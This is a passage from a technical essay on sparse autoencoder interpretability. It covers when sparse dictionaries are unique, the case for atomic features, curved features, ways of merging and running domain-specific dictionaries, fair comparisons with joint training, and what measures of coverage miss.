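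The merged dictionary can also represent 18:00, which neither domain contains, by using the latents for 16:00 and 20:00 at a strength of 0.58 each. But this works only because the example assumes a full circle. Another model's activations could be the same on both arcs but leave the plane between 16:00 and 20:00. Training on the two domains would produce the same dictionaries for both models, so comparing the dictionaries could not distinguish the models. The inspector would have to run the model on text about early evening.

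Overlap therefore serves a different purpose here than in manifold learning. A manifold method needs common points to join two pieces, but here the shared vector space already connects the arcs. Shared texts are useful for checking whether two latents fire together, though finding out what the model does in the gap requires texts from the gap itself.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

A separate branch of mathematics asks when the directions themselves are determined. Suppose that every activation is exactly a sum of M underlying features,

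$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, a_i = Az$$

where the directions $a_i$ have length 1 and form the columns of A, and the strengths $z_i$ are never negative. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, build on earlier results that make A unique, apart from the order of its columns, among dictionaries with the same M and K. In their version, the conditions are:

1. **Sparsity.** At most K of the strengths are above zero on any input.
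2. **Distinguishable combinations.** There is a constant γ > 0 such that $\|Av\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries. The number is 2K because subtracting one set of K strengths from another can leave 2K non-zero entries. If such a difference gave Av = 0, two different sets of features would produce the same activation.
3. **Richness.** Every set of K features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary too much to fit into finitely many subspaces of fewer than K dimensions.

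Peng and colleagues proved a stronger result and checked it in the proof language Lean. Under these conditions, no exact dictionary that meets the second condition can describe every input with fewer than K features. Any such dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some input. They illustrate this with someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree elsewhere, the person needs a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so the smaller vocabulary makes some descriptions longer.

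The third condition is extremely demanding. Even 1,000 features, taken ten at a time, form about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, more than any corpus could contain, so an inspector can't check the condition. The features can still exist if the training corpus lacks some of these sets, because the theorem covers everything the model could process.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces these conditions with weaker ones that depend on the data. Combinations must be distinguishable only when they arise from pairs of inputs that occur in the data. For every feature, there must also be some chance that two randomly chosen inputs share that feature and no other. For every two features, there must be some chance that one input has the first, another has the second, and the inputs share no features. If strengths also vary enough and reconstruction error is low,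 two training runs must give nearly the same directions and strengths, apart from differences in order and sign.

A narrow domain can easily fail this test. If a feature for clinical language is present on every token of a medical corpus, at varying strength, any two tokens share it. No two tokens share *only* negation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will separate negation from clinical language. Adding contracts to the corpus helps, because a negated clinical token and a negated contract token may share only negation. Pooled text can therefore pass the test even if neither domain passes it alone. Merging two finished dictionaries doesn't recreate the comparison that training on pooled text would have made, which is another reason to start from a base dictionary trained on broad text.

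### Does training find the unique dictionary?

A unique dictionary is useful only if training can find it. Nelson and colleagues started with TopK SAEs and made three changes. They first allowed negative strengths, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. They then added a penalty that makes combinations easier to distinguish, and finally an encoder that refines its output in five steps. In the table, "cosine" is the average match between directions from two training runs, and "overlap" is the fraction of latents active in either run that are active in both.

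| Design | Artificial data: cosine | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

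On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, the final design was almost perfectly consistent. On the language model, it had the lowest reconstruction error but was the least consistent. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which settles on different solutions in different runs. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of a fixed set of directions. The theorem may also not apply, because it guarantees close agreement only when the error is small, and an error of 0.148 is about 15% of the squared length of a typical input.

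The table also shows that stable directions don't guarantee stable firing. The TopK runs on Pythia had an average cosine of 0.81, but only 40% of their active latents overlapped. Nelson and colleagues proved that two encoders can reconstruct equally well while using different latents, even with the same fixed dictionary. Two encoders may therefore identify different features in a particular text, even if they share a merged dictionary's list of directions.

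*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) shows that training can fail badly even when a true set of features exists. Plascencia generated data from 256 known directions in 64 dimensions and trained 200 ReLU SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set at a cosine similarity of 0.95. The best setting recovered an average of 3.6% of the features, and the SAEs' latents were active 10 to 28 times as densely as the features in the data. Doubling the training time for one setting made almost no difference, and none of 3,300 further runs with a more common training procedure recovered the full set.

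This setup was unusually hard because about eight features were active at once in only 64 dimensions, and newer SAE designs might do better. Even so, an SAE's failure to find a true set of features in a language model doesn't show that none exists.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that much of the variation between dictionaries is what we should expect if a true set exists and each dictionary is too small to hold it. They call members of this set *atomic features*. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature i is present, and the features are numbered from most to least common, a dictionary with m latents recovers feature i whenever

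$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

for some constant C. In words, a feature has to be common compared with everything that doesn't fit into the dictionary. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is close to the best possible for its size, that it uses exactly K latents per input, and that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others.

These frequencies are for the dictionary's own training text, so the theorem partly supports the idea behind domain dictionaries. But the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th feature falls as $1/i^2$, the theorem covers a number of features proportional to √m, and √131,072 is only 362. Simulations by Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

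Tests of the theory used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of directions matched. The match rate never exceeded 15% for principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation, so similarity between the collections is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

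The theory predicts that a general feature may split into its special cases and disappear as dictionaries grow, but should return once there is room for both it and them. In the dictionary of 512 latents, the latent for text beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the examples beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in the dictionary of 2,048 and rose back to 95% in the largest. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents caused the splitting.

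This is good evidence that larger dictionaries don't just keep dividing features into finer pieces, but weaker evidence for a unique set of features. A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for a match, as the layer error showed, and even so, 41 to 74% of directions had no match across collections. Peng and colleagues also haven't tested the theory on the residual stream.

### Curved features

The clinic dictionary shows why curved features are awkward for this theory. Its two latents reconstruct every time between 08:00 and 16:00 exactly, but adding latents between them reduces the total strength needed, and therefore the sparsity penalty. The table gives the average total strength for evenly spaced latents, assuming that all times on the arc are equally common and the encoder finds the best strengths.

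| Latents on the arc | Average total strength |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.02 |

Each added latent brings the total closer to its lower limit of 1, so the penalty always favours a finer division. With three or more latents in the same plane, one direction is a combination of two others, so the second condition for uniqueness fails for any K of 2 or more. If times all around the clock were equally common, rotating a full circle of latents by any angle would give an equally good dictionary. This would be the same arbitrary rotation that manifold methods have to deal with, but within the plane.

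Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and saw this tiling happen. The loss kept falling gradually as dozens of latents divided up the circle. In a large dictionary, these latents could take the place of rarer features. Michaud and colleagues model this by letting the frequency of the i-th feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on a curved feature with n latents fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If β is less than α, the number of features that N latents discover grows only as

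$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, ten times as many latents would capture only about 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, a single curved feature took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million latents captured only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in language models is unknown. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance of the points from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Real features may well vary in strength like this. Peng and colleagues add that a curve doesn't have to be a feature in its own right, because activations can trace an arc when one ordinary feature weakens as another strengthens. They report that small sets of latents reproduce the curved arrangements of dates and colours in their embedding models.

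### Is there a true set of features?

Peng and colleagues think there may be a true set of features, and that larger dictionaries with well-chosen sparsity will recover more of it. Song and colleagues argue that poor training choices cause much of the disagreement between runs, which fits this view. Nelson and colleagues don't assume a true set, but they point out that two runs that find different mechanisms can't both have found the true one.

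Others, such as Leask and colleagues, treat a dictionary as a useful description that depends on its purpose. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) argues that the usual SAE design assumes too simple a structure, because some features are hierarchical or can't be read out linearly. Its alternative picks one latent at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before picking the next. On artificial hierarchies, this preserved structure that ordinary SAEs lost. If the features found depend on the encoder, two dictionaries can differ because their designers made different assumptions about the model.

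I would find the first view much more convincing if its predictions held for the residual stream under a stricter test. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atomic features. If that view is right, another dictionary of that size, trained from a different seed on different text, should contain nearly all the same common features, with a cosine similarity of around 0.96 and the same pattern of firing. Agreement between such dictionaries should also keep rising as they get larger and train on more data.

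The best evidence for the second view would be two dictionaries that are equally sparse, reconstruct almost perfectly and still disagree as they grow. Plascencia's result means that researchers would also have to rule out a failure of training, which they could do by using the same recipe on artificial data with known features and similar statistics. If the recipe recovers those features but gives inconsistent results on the model, the inconsistency probably comes from the model's activations. Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder comes close to this pattern, but their artificial data was much simpler than a language model's activations, and the reconstruction error on Pythia was far higher.

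The answer may also differ between features. Every good dictionary could find the same single direction for a person's name. For the time of day, they could all find the same plane but divide it differently. The inspector would do better to record the four latents from the clinic and security dictionaries as one two-dimensional feature with two untested gaps than as four separate features.

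## Running the merged dictionary on the model

At this point, the merged dictionary is a list of latents with a record for each. To use it in an audit, an inspector has to run it on the model, and the contributions of the latents that fire on a token must add up to approximately the model's activation at that token. Good matching doesn't guarantee this, because each latent learned when and how strongly to fire alongside the other latents in its own dictionary, and it may now run with hundreds of thousands of latents it wasn't trained with. Latents from different dictionaries can supply the same missing direction twice, or fire on text where nothing is missing.

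### Adding the same direction twice

In the first section's worked example, the base dictionary left a residual of (0.1, 0.1, 0), a squared error of 0.02. A medical addition could reconstruct this residual with one latent that points along (0.71, 0.71, 0) and fires at 0.14. Suppose a legal addition, trained separately on top of the same base, has learned the same latent. The error falls to zero where only one of them fires, but where both fire, their sum overshoots and leaves a residual of (−0.1, −0.1, 0), with the same squared error of 0.02 as with no additions.

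If m additions each supply the same missing direction at its full strength f, the squared error is $(m-1)^2 f^2$. With three additions, the squared error is four times the original, and with ten it is 81 times.

Clustering removes exact duplicates beforehand, but near-duplicates can also increase the error. Suppose the missing part has length 1 and lies halfway between two latents with a cosine of c, and each latent fires as strongly as it should if it were the only one firing. One latent leaves a squared error of (1 − c)/2, while both together leave c². At a cosine of 0.6, that is 0.20 for one latent and 0.36 for two. The pair leaves a larger error than either latent alone whenever c is above 0.5, so a merge that removes duplicates only above 0.7 can keep pairs that interfere with each other.

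Tests on each domain's own text will mostly miss this fault, because the other domains' additions are usually inactive there. The fault shows up on text that spans domains, such as the medical negligence judgments suggested earlier for the shared evaluation corpus.

### Firing outside the domain

A latent's firing threshold suits the text used to set it. Suppose a chemistry latent was trained on text in which "solution" nearly always means a liquid. Nothing in that training discouraged it from firing on "a solution to the housing crisis". If the base dictionary already reconstructs that token well and the latent fires on it with strength f, the squared error rises by f².

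Even a low rate of false firing can outweigh the benefit of correct firing, because most text lies outside any one domain. If 10,000 of a million tokens are chemistry, a latent that fires correctly on 1% of them and wrongly on 0.05% of the rest will have 100 correct firings and 495 wrong ones. If each correct firing lowers the error by as much as each wrong one raises it, the latent makes the overall reconstruction worse, even though it improves reconstruction on the chemistry tokens. An inspector should therefore set thresholds on a mix of domain text and other text, in roughly the same proportions as the audit.

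Heindrich, Torr and colleagues found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) that latents can be unreliable outside the data used to choose them. They looked for latents in Gemma Scope that indicate whether Gemma 2 can answer a question, and fitted a scale and cut-off for each on one reading-comprehension dataset. The best latents were about 80% accurate on that dataset. Several also did well on equations with missing variables, but results on yes/no questions were poor. Combining latents improved accuracy on the original dataset but did no better elsewhere than the best single latent. This evidence is indirect because the experiment tests the choice of latents more than their effect on reconstruction.

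An inspector can check for both faults without running the model again. Let r be the residual left by the whole merged dictionary on some token. Removing a latent with strength f and a direction d of length 1 changes the squared error by

$$f^2 + 2f\,(r \cdot d)$$

If the average over the tokens where the latent fires is negative, the dictionary reconstructs those tokens better without the latent. In the doubled example, f is 0.14 and r · d is −0.14, which gives −0.02. Both duplicates get this score, but removing both would bring back the original gap, so the inspector has to remove one and recalculate. It also helps to average over each domain separately. A latent that improves reconstruction on chemistry but worsens it elsewhere needs a higher threshold or a better firing rule rather than deletion.

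### One base dictionary with three additions

The most direct test of separate additions comes from Koriagin and colleagues, who call their version of the residual recipe SAE Boost. If $\hat{x}$ is the fixed base dictionary's reconstruction of the activation x, an addition learns to predict the residual e:

$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = D\,\sigma(Vx + b)$$

Here V and b are the addition's encoder weights and biases, σ is the rule that keeps only the strongest latents, and the columns of D are the directions they add. Training lowers $\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$ plus a sparsity penalty. The addition has no constant offset, so it contributes nothing when its latents are silent. With N additions, the full reconstruction is

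$$\hat{x} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{e}^{(i)}$$

Each added dictionary learns to reconstruct the whole residual on text from its own domain, but training doesn't prevent two of them from reconstructing the same part.

The main experiments used layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B and a base dictionary trained on educational web pages. Each addition had 1,024 latents and was trained on a billion tokens. About five of its latents fired on a typical token from its domain. During training, a rule kept only the strongest latents in each batch. Koriagin and colleagues then replaced this rule with fixed thresholds, which they set using each dictionary's own training text.

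| Domain | Explained variance, base | Explained variance, with addition | Prediction loss, base | Prediction loss, with addition | Active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 | 57 to 62 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 | 47 to 52 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 | 56 to 61 |

The prediction loss is the model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction. The largest gain was on Russian, which the base dictionary handled worst. A public dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B already explained 0.657 of the variance on Russian text, and an addition raised this only to 0.713. Increasing the UN addition's budget from five active latents to 50 raised explained variance only from 0.774 to 0.798, but increased the total number of active latents from 61 to 106.

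Koriagin and colleagues then ran all three additions at once.

| Text | One addition | All three | Active latents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 0.717–0.719 | 0.712–0.715 | 50–51 to 52 |
| UN debates | 0.774 | 0.770 | 61 to 62 |
| Chemistry | 0.716 | 0.711 | 52 to 54 |
| Russian | 0.725 | 0.714 | 62 to 66 |

On general text, the base dictionary alone explained 0.719 of the variance. With what should be the same three additions on the same kind of text, the paper reports 0.715, 0.712 and 0.713 in different places, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. The drop on Russian text is larger and seems to come from latents firing when they shouldn't. The chemistry and UN additions activated about four more latents on a typical Russian token, and the reconstruction got worse.

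Two of the alternatives also add 1,024 latents per domain. "Extended SAE" adds new latents to the base dictionary and trains only those. "SAE Stitching" fine-tunes the whole base dictionary on the domain, then adds the latents that changed most to the original dictionary. Full fine-tuning without added latents fits the domain best but badly damages reconstruction of general text. Each cell below gives explained variance first with one domain's latents, then with all three domains'.

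| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text, all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAE Boost | 0.774, 0.770 | 0.716, 0.711 | 0.725, 0.714 | 0.712–0.715 |
| Extended SAE | 0.774, 0.760 | 0.726, 0.712 | 0.741, 0.720 | 0.701–0.708 |
| SAE Stitching | 0.703, 0.670 | 0.590, 0.510 | 0.505, 0.503 | 0.674–0.685 |

Extended SAE outperformed SAE Boost on chemistry and Russian, but it used more active latents. On Russian, it used 71 to SAE Boost's 62 with one domain, and 81 to 66 with three. Its performance also fell more when the domains ran together.

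SAE Stitching, the closest of these methods to merging finished dictionaries, performed worst. With all three domains added, it explained less of the UN and chemistry text than the base dictionary alone. One likely reason is double counting, since each transplanted latent is an altered copy of one still in the base. The strengths of the transplanted latents were also trained alongside other fine-tuned latents that were not transplanted.

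### From three unrelated domains to fifty related ones

Chemistry, Russian and UN debates have little text in common, so their additions should rarely fire together, and the experiment hardly tests double counting. Merging additions for fifty medical specialties would be a much harder test, because notes from cardiology, nephrology and intensive care mention many of the same drugs. If the base lacks a latent for one of those drugs, ten additions might each learn it. On a token where all ten fire at full strength, the squared error along that direction is 81 times what the base left.

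False firing would probably grow as well. Three additions lower the explained variance on general text by 0.004 to 0.007. If the wrong firings of different additions point in unrelated directions, their squared errors add up, and fifty additions would lower explained variance by 0.07 to 0.12, from 0.719 to between 0.60 and 0.65. If the additions all produce the same error, the total squared error grows with the square of their number. These are extrapolations from a very small effect, but a loss that looks negligible with three domains might not be with fifty.

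### Ways of running many dictionaries together

Adding the outputs is only one way to run a merged dictionary.

| Method | Double counting | False firing | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum the outputs | Possible wherever two dictionaries fire | Possible | Errors accumulate |
| Route each token to one dictionary | None between dictionaries | Less, if the routing is right | Poor on text that spans domains |
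| Work out the active latents again | Mostly avoided | Less, because each latent must reduce the error | Changes when latents fire |
| Retrain briefly from the merged list | Training discourages it | Training discourages it, if the text is broad | Latents move |

**Summing.** *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2025) proves that a weighted sum of several SAEs' outputs equals the output of one SAE that contains all their latents, with each latent's strength multiplied by its dictionary's weight. An unweighted sum of two complete dictionaries' outputs would be about twice as large as it should be, because each dictionary reconstructs the whole activation. SAE Boost can use a weight of 1 for each addition because the additions predict only a residual.

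Averaging fixes the scale but weakens any direction that few dictionaries contain. If m of eight complete dictionaries fully represent a direction of strength 1 and the others lack it, the average leaves a squared error of $(1 - m/8)^2$. This error is zero when all eight have the direction but 0.77 when only one does. Averaging is therefore a poor choice for domain dictionaries, which are made for their rare latents.

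Gadgil and colleagues tested averaging on eight SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. They also tested boosting, in which each SAE after the first reconstructs the residual left by the earlier ones. For comparison, they trained one expanded SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble and a similar number of them active.

| Model | Expanded SAE | Average of eight | Boosting with eight |
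| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GELU-1L (one layer) | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |

The figures are explained variance on unseen text. Boosting scored highest on all three models, and its latents also had closer matches across repeated runs than the expanded SAE's latents did. But every SAE in the experiment was trained on the same broad text, and Gadgil and colleagues leave ensembles of SAEs trained on different subdomains to future work.

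As in boosting, the legal addition could train on whatever the base and the medical addition leave, to avoid double counting between domains. It would then not need to relearn a direction that the medical addition already supplies. But the additions would no longer be independent. Their order would matter, and an inspector who later replaces the medical addition may have to retrain everything after it.

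Duplicates can also spoil an experiment even when the reconstruction is good. In a version of the profession test described earlier, Gadgil and colleagues removed the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and measured how much the classifier improved. A score of 1 would match a classifier trained on balanced data. For professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066, the expanded SAE 0.047 and averaging 0.021. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the averaged ensemble held more than 20 similar gender latents, so removing 20 left some in place. An inspector who removes one latent for deception from a merged dictionary could likewise be misled if duplicates of it remain.

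**Routing.** Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of small SAEs, called experts, and a router that sends each activation to one of them. This Switch SAE reconstructed activations worse than a single TopK SAE with the same total number of latents. It did better than a TopK SAE that used the same computation per activation, because it could hold several times as many latents. The experts also learned duplicates. Between 5% and 10% of latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another latent, compared with almost none in the single SAE. Mudide and colleagues explain that features can't be divided into groups that never occur together, so several experts need the same common features.

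Ready-made domain dictionaries would have this problem too. A router that sends a medical negligence judgment to only the legal or only the medical dictionary loses the other's latents. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, activated several experts at once and let all their latents compete for a fixed number of active places. On both web text and biomedical questions, using two experts gave much lower error and steadier training than using one, and using more than two added little. Their comparison with a single TopK SAE is less informative, because that SAE had 768 latents and theirs had 24,576.

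Mixture-of-experts language models have their own router, which sends each token through only a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own bank of 512 latents, and for each token used only the banks of the eight experts the model had chosen. This explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same number of latents, organised by the experts' rank on each token, reached 0.481, and another with the same banks but randomly reassigned experts reached 0.387. Part of the gain comes from the model's architecture, because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the model's dimensions. Bistras and Johnson did not test the effect on the model's predictions, and an expert isn't a subject such as medicine. Still, a merged dictionary for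 such a model could use the model's own routing instead of a guess about the domain.

An inspector can keep the merged list of directions but recompute which latents are active using *matching pursuit* instead of the separate firing rules. Matching pursuit picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. In the doubled example, the first latent removes the whole residual of (0.1, 0.1, 0), so its duplicate has nothing left to fit.

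*From Flat to Hierarchical* builds this search into an SAE and tests it mainly on vision models. The learned directions overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the ones selected for any given input overlapped less, which is useful for a merged list full of near-duplicates. Extra steps never increased the error, whereas TopK SAEs could get worse when the number of latents differed from training. However, these SAEs learned their directions with the search in place, so the results may not carry over to directions from other SAEs.

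With twenty dictionaries of 16,384 latents each and activations of 2,500 coordinates, each step of the search takes about 820 million multiplications. Fifty steps take about 41 billion per token, several times what a model with seven billion parameters uses to process the token. Searching only among latents that fire under their original rules would take far fewer.

A more serious drawback is that the search changes what the latents mean. A chemistry latent might now fire on a poem because its direction happens to fit, even though its explanation describes the tokens it fired on under the old rule. The inspector would have to rewrite and retest the explanations.

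In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues used a pool of latents as the starting point for a new SAE. They pooled the latents of GPT-2 dictionaries that differed only by seed, using the greedy removal described earlier with a cosine threshold of 0.7. They then estimated how often each pooled latent reappears across the runs, built a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible ones, and trained it on about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for the original dictionaries.

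After this short training, the pooled dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and was more stable across seeds. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents performed worse than even a randomly initialised SAE given the same short training. On standard tests of usefulness, the pooled dictionary was slightly better at detecting concepts with a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at removing unwanted correlations (0.258 against 0.269).

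The experiment pooled dictionaries trained from different seeds, and its rule of favouring latents that reappear across dictionaries would work poorly across domains. Suppose an inspector has five dictionaries for each of ten domains, and one latent appears in all five medical dictionaries but in no others. It reappears in only 4 of the other 49 dictionaries, or 8%, so the rule would probably discard it in favour of latents for punctuation. Counting reappearance within each domain would avoid this. The short training would also need text from every domain, because latents for a missing domain could drift or be replaced.

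Retraining would address both faults, since latents that overshoot or misfire raise the loss, but it would also change the latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that some became less reproducible during the short training, which suggests that unstable directions help reconstruction. The inspector would need to compare each latent with its starting point and update the merge records.

### Training one dictionary on everything

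The obvious alternative to merging is to train a single dictionary on all the text at once. Its latents are trained together from the start, so the loss rises immediately if two of them supply the same direction or if a chemistry latent activates wrongly on news articles. If the inspector has all the text and a final list of domains, the case for joint training is strong in principle.

The simplest approach is to train on mixed data. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole base dictionary on various mixtures of general and UN text, for various numbers of steps, and found that SAE Boost balanced the two kinds of text better. But fine-tuning as they describe it adds no latents, so SAE Boost had 1,024 more latents than the fine-tuned dictionary. The comparison also covers only one domain.

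Another option is to nest the dictionary's widths, a design often called a Matryoshka SAE. The first few latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This makes a narrow latent less likely to take over a general one's role. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests the design on 20 artificial concepts arranged in a hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE avoided absorption, unlike ordinary SAEs, but distorted the similarities between concepts on the same level. A related design trains one dictionary to work with several numbers of active latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, this design lowered the share of unstable latents on GPT-2 from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

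A third form learns shared and private parts together. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) does this for several vision models. Each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1, which sends a fraction g of the latent's strength to a dictionary shared by all the models and the rest to a private dictionary for each model. One term in the loss requires the shared dictionary to reconstruct well alone, so that the private ones don't dominate the reconstruction. Another encourages the same shared latents to activate across models on the same image. The shared part explained 0.54 of the variance, and the two parts together explained 0.60.

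When combining domains, the private dictionaries could hold medical or legal latents, and the shared dictionary could hold latents for grammar and punctuation. The reward for agreement would not carry over directly, because several models can process the same image but a clinical note has no exact legal counterpart. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary across several language models and can add a new model later while keeping that dictionary frozen. A similar design might make it possible to add new domains without retraining the shared dictionary.

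Joint training requires data from every domain, but a hospital may be willing to release only a dictionary and not the notes it was trained on. Mixing the data also dilutes rare terms and requires a new training run for every domain, as described earlier.

### A fair comparison

No experiment described here compares a merged dictionary from many domains with a jointly trained one on equal terms. For a fair comparison, the two must have the same number of latents, the same number of latents active on a typical token, and the same number of training tokens.

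Suppose the merged dictionary consists of a base with 16,384 latents, trained on one billion tokens, and twenty additions with 1,024 latents each, trained on 200 million tokens each. The single SAE it is compared with should have 36,864 latents and train on the same five billion tokens. If the inspector removes 6,000 duplicates, the single SAE should have 6,000 fewer latents as well. The token count must include every token used to produce the merged dictionary. By that measure, a GPT-2 dictionary pooled from ten runs used ten billion tokens, not just 2 million, and should be compared with a single SAE trained on ten billion.

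When the merged dictionary is compared with another dictionary, both should have the same number of active latents on each kind of text. This number varies because the added latents fire more on some kinds of text than others. SAE Boost with three domains used 52 active latents on general text and 66 on Russian, so a dictionary fixed at 60 would have an advantage on general text and a disadvantage on Russian. Training the other dictionary at several levels of sparsity and comparing at equal counts would solve this.

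The joint dictionary takes more compute to train on the same number of tokens because it updates all its latents on every token. This hardly matters for a model with seven billion parameters, because producing the activations takes several times as much compute as training a dictionary of this size. For much wider dictionaries, it could change which approach performs better, as it did for the Switch SAE, so the comparison should then report results at both equal tokens and equal compute.

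Both dictionaries should run on unseen text from each domain, on text from none of them, and on text that spans several. The text that spans several domains matters most, because double counting would appear there. This text should also be new to the experimenters. Bistras and Johnson had consulted their evaluation text during development, and they knew their own design's results before they trained the controls. They point out that either could have favoured their design. The comparison should also include a removal test like the one for gender, since a dictionary can reconstruct activations well and still contain a second copy of a latent that the inspector has removed.

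## Estimating what the merged dictionary misses

A merged dictionary can run well on the model and still lack many of the model's features. An inspector who reports that it "covers 95%" has to say 95% of what, because the same dictionary can score 99% on one measure and 10% on another.

### Four meanings of coverage

A hypothetical model has 10,100 features, which occur independently and have orthogonal directions. Each feature adds strength 1 when present. A hundred features are common, each present on 10% of tokens, and the other 10,000 are rare, each present on one token in 20,000. The merged dictionary perfectly represents all the common features and 900 of the rare ones, but has no latents for the other 9,100.

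| Share of what? | Formula | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs reconstructed within a squared error of ε | $\Pr\big(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\big)$ | 63% for ε = 0; 92% for ε = 1 |
| Variance | $1 - \dfrac{E\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{E\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$ | 95% |
| The model's loss recovered | $\dfrac{L_{\text{wiped}}-L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{wiped}}-L_{\text{original}}}$ | 99.4% |
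| Features found | $\dfrac{\text{features with a latent}}{\text{all features}}$ | 10% |

A feature present on a share p of tokens contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, so the common features contribute 9 units and all the rare ones together contribute only 0.5. The dictionary therefore leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained, although it lacks 91% of the rare features. For the loss, the example assumes an original loss of 2, a loss of 10 with the activation set to zero, and an extra 0.1 for each missing feature on a token. The average token contains 0.455 missing features.

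An inspector can measure the first three quantities on any corpus. The fourth has an unknown denominator, and even its numerator depends on what counts as finding a feature. A latent with the right direction is little use if it doesn't fire when the feature is present. In an experiment with known features, Shi and colleagues found that 22 had a matching latent with a cosine above 0.90, but two of those latents never fired when the feature was present in a well-trained dictionary, and up to 17 never did in a degraded one.

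In real models, explained variance can be even more misleading than in the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. These values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. If that direction holds a share w of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of everything else is

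$$\frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w}$$

Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this direction. For GPT-2, where w is 0.97, a dictionary that explains 99.6% of the total misses about 13% of the variance outside the direction. Ignoring the first token of each text solves the problem only in some models. It reduces the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen. The inspector should therefore also calculate explained variance without the dominant direction.

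A part of the activation with little variance can also have a large effect on behaviour. In another experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. They built the smaller part, typically 6 to 7% of the variance, from directions that make the model more likely to produce particular words. Swapping this part for that of a second concept put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication of it. If the result holds, a dictionary could miss only 7% of the variance but most of what matters for the answer.

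### What the residual can reveal

If the dictionary lacks features, some trace of them should be in the residual. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for it in open dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted the matrix B that best predicts the residual from the activation, which divides the activation into three parts:

$$x = \hat{x} + Bx + n(x)$$

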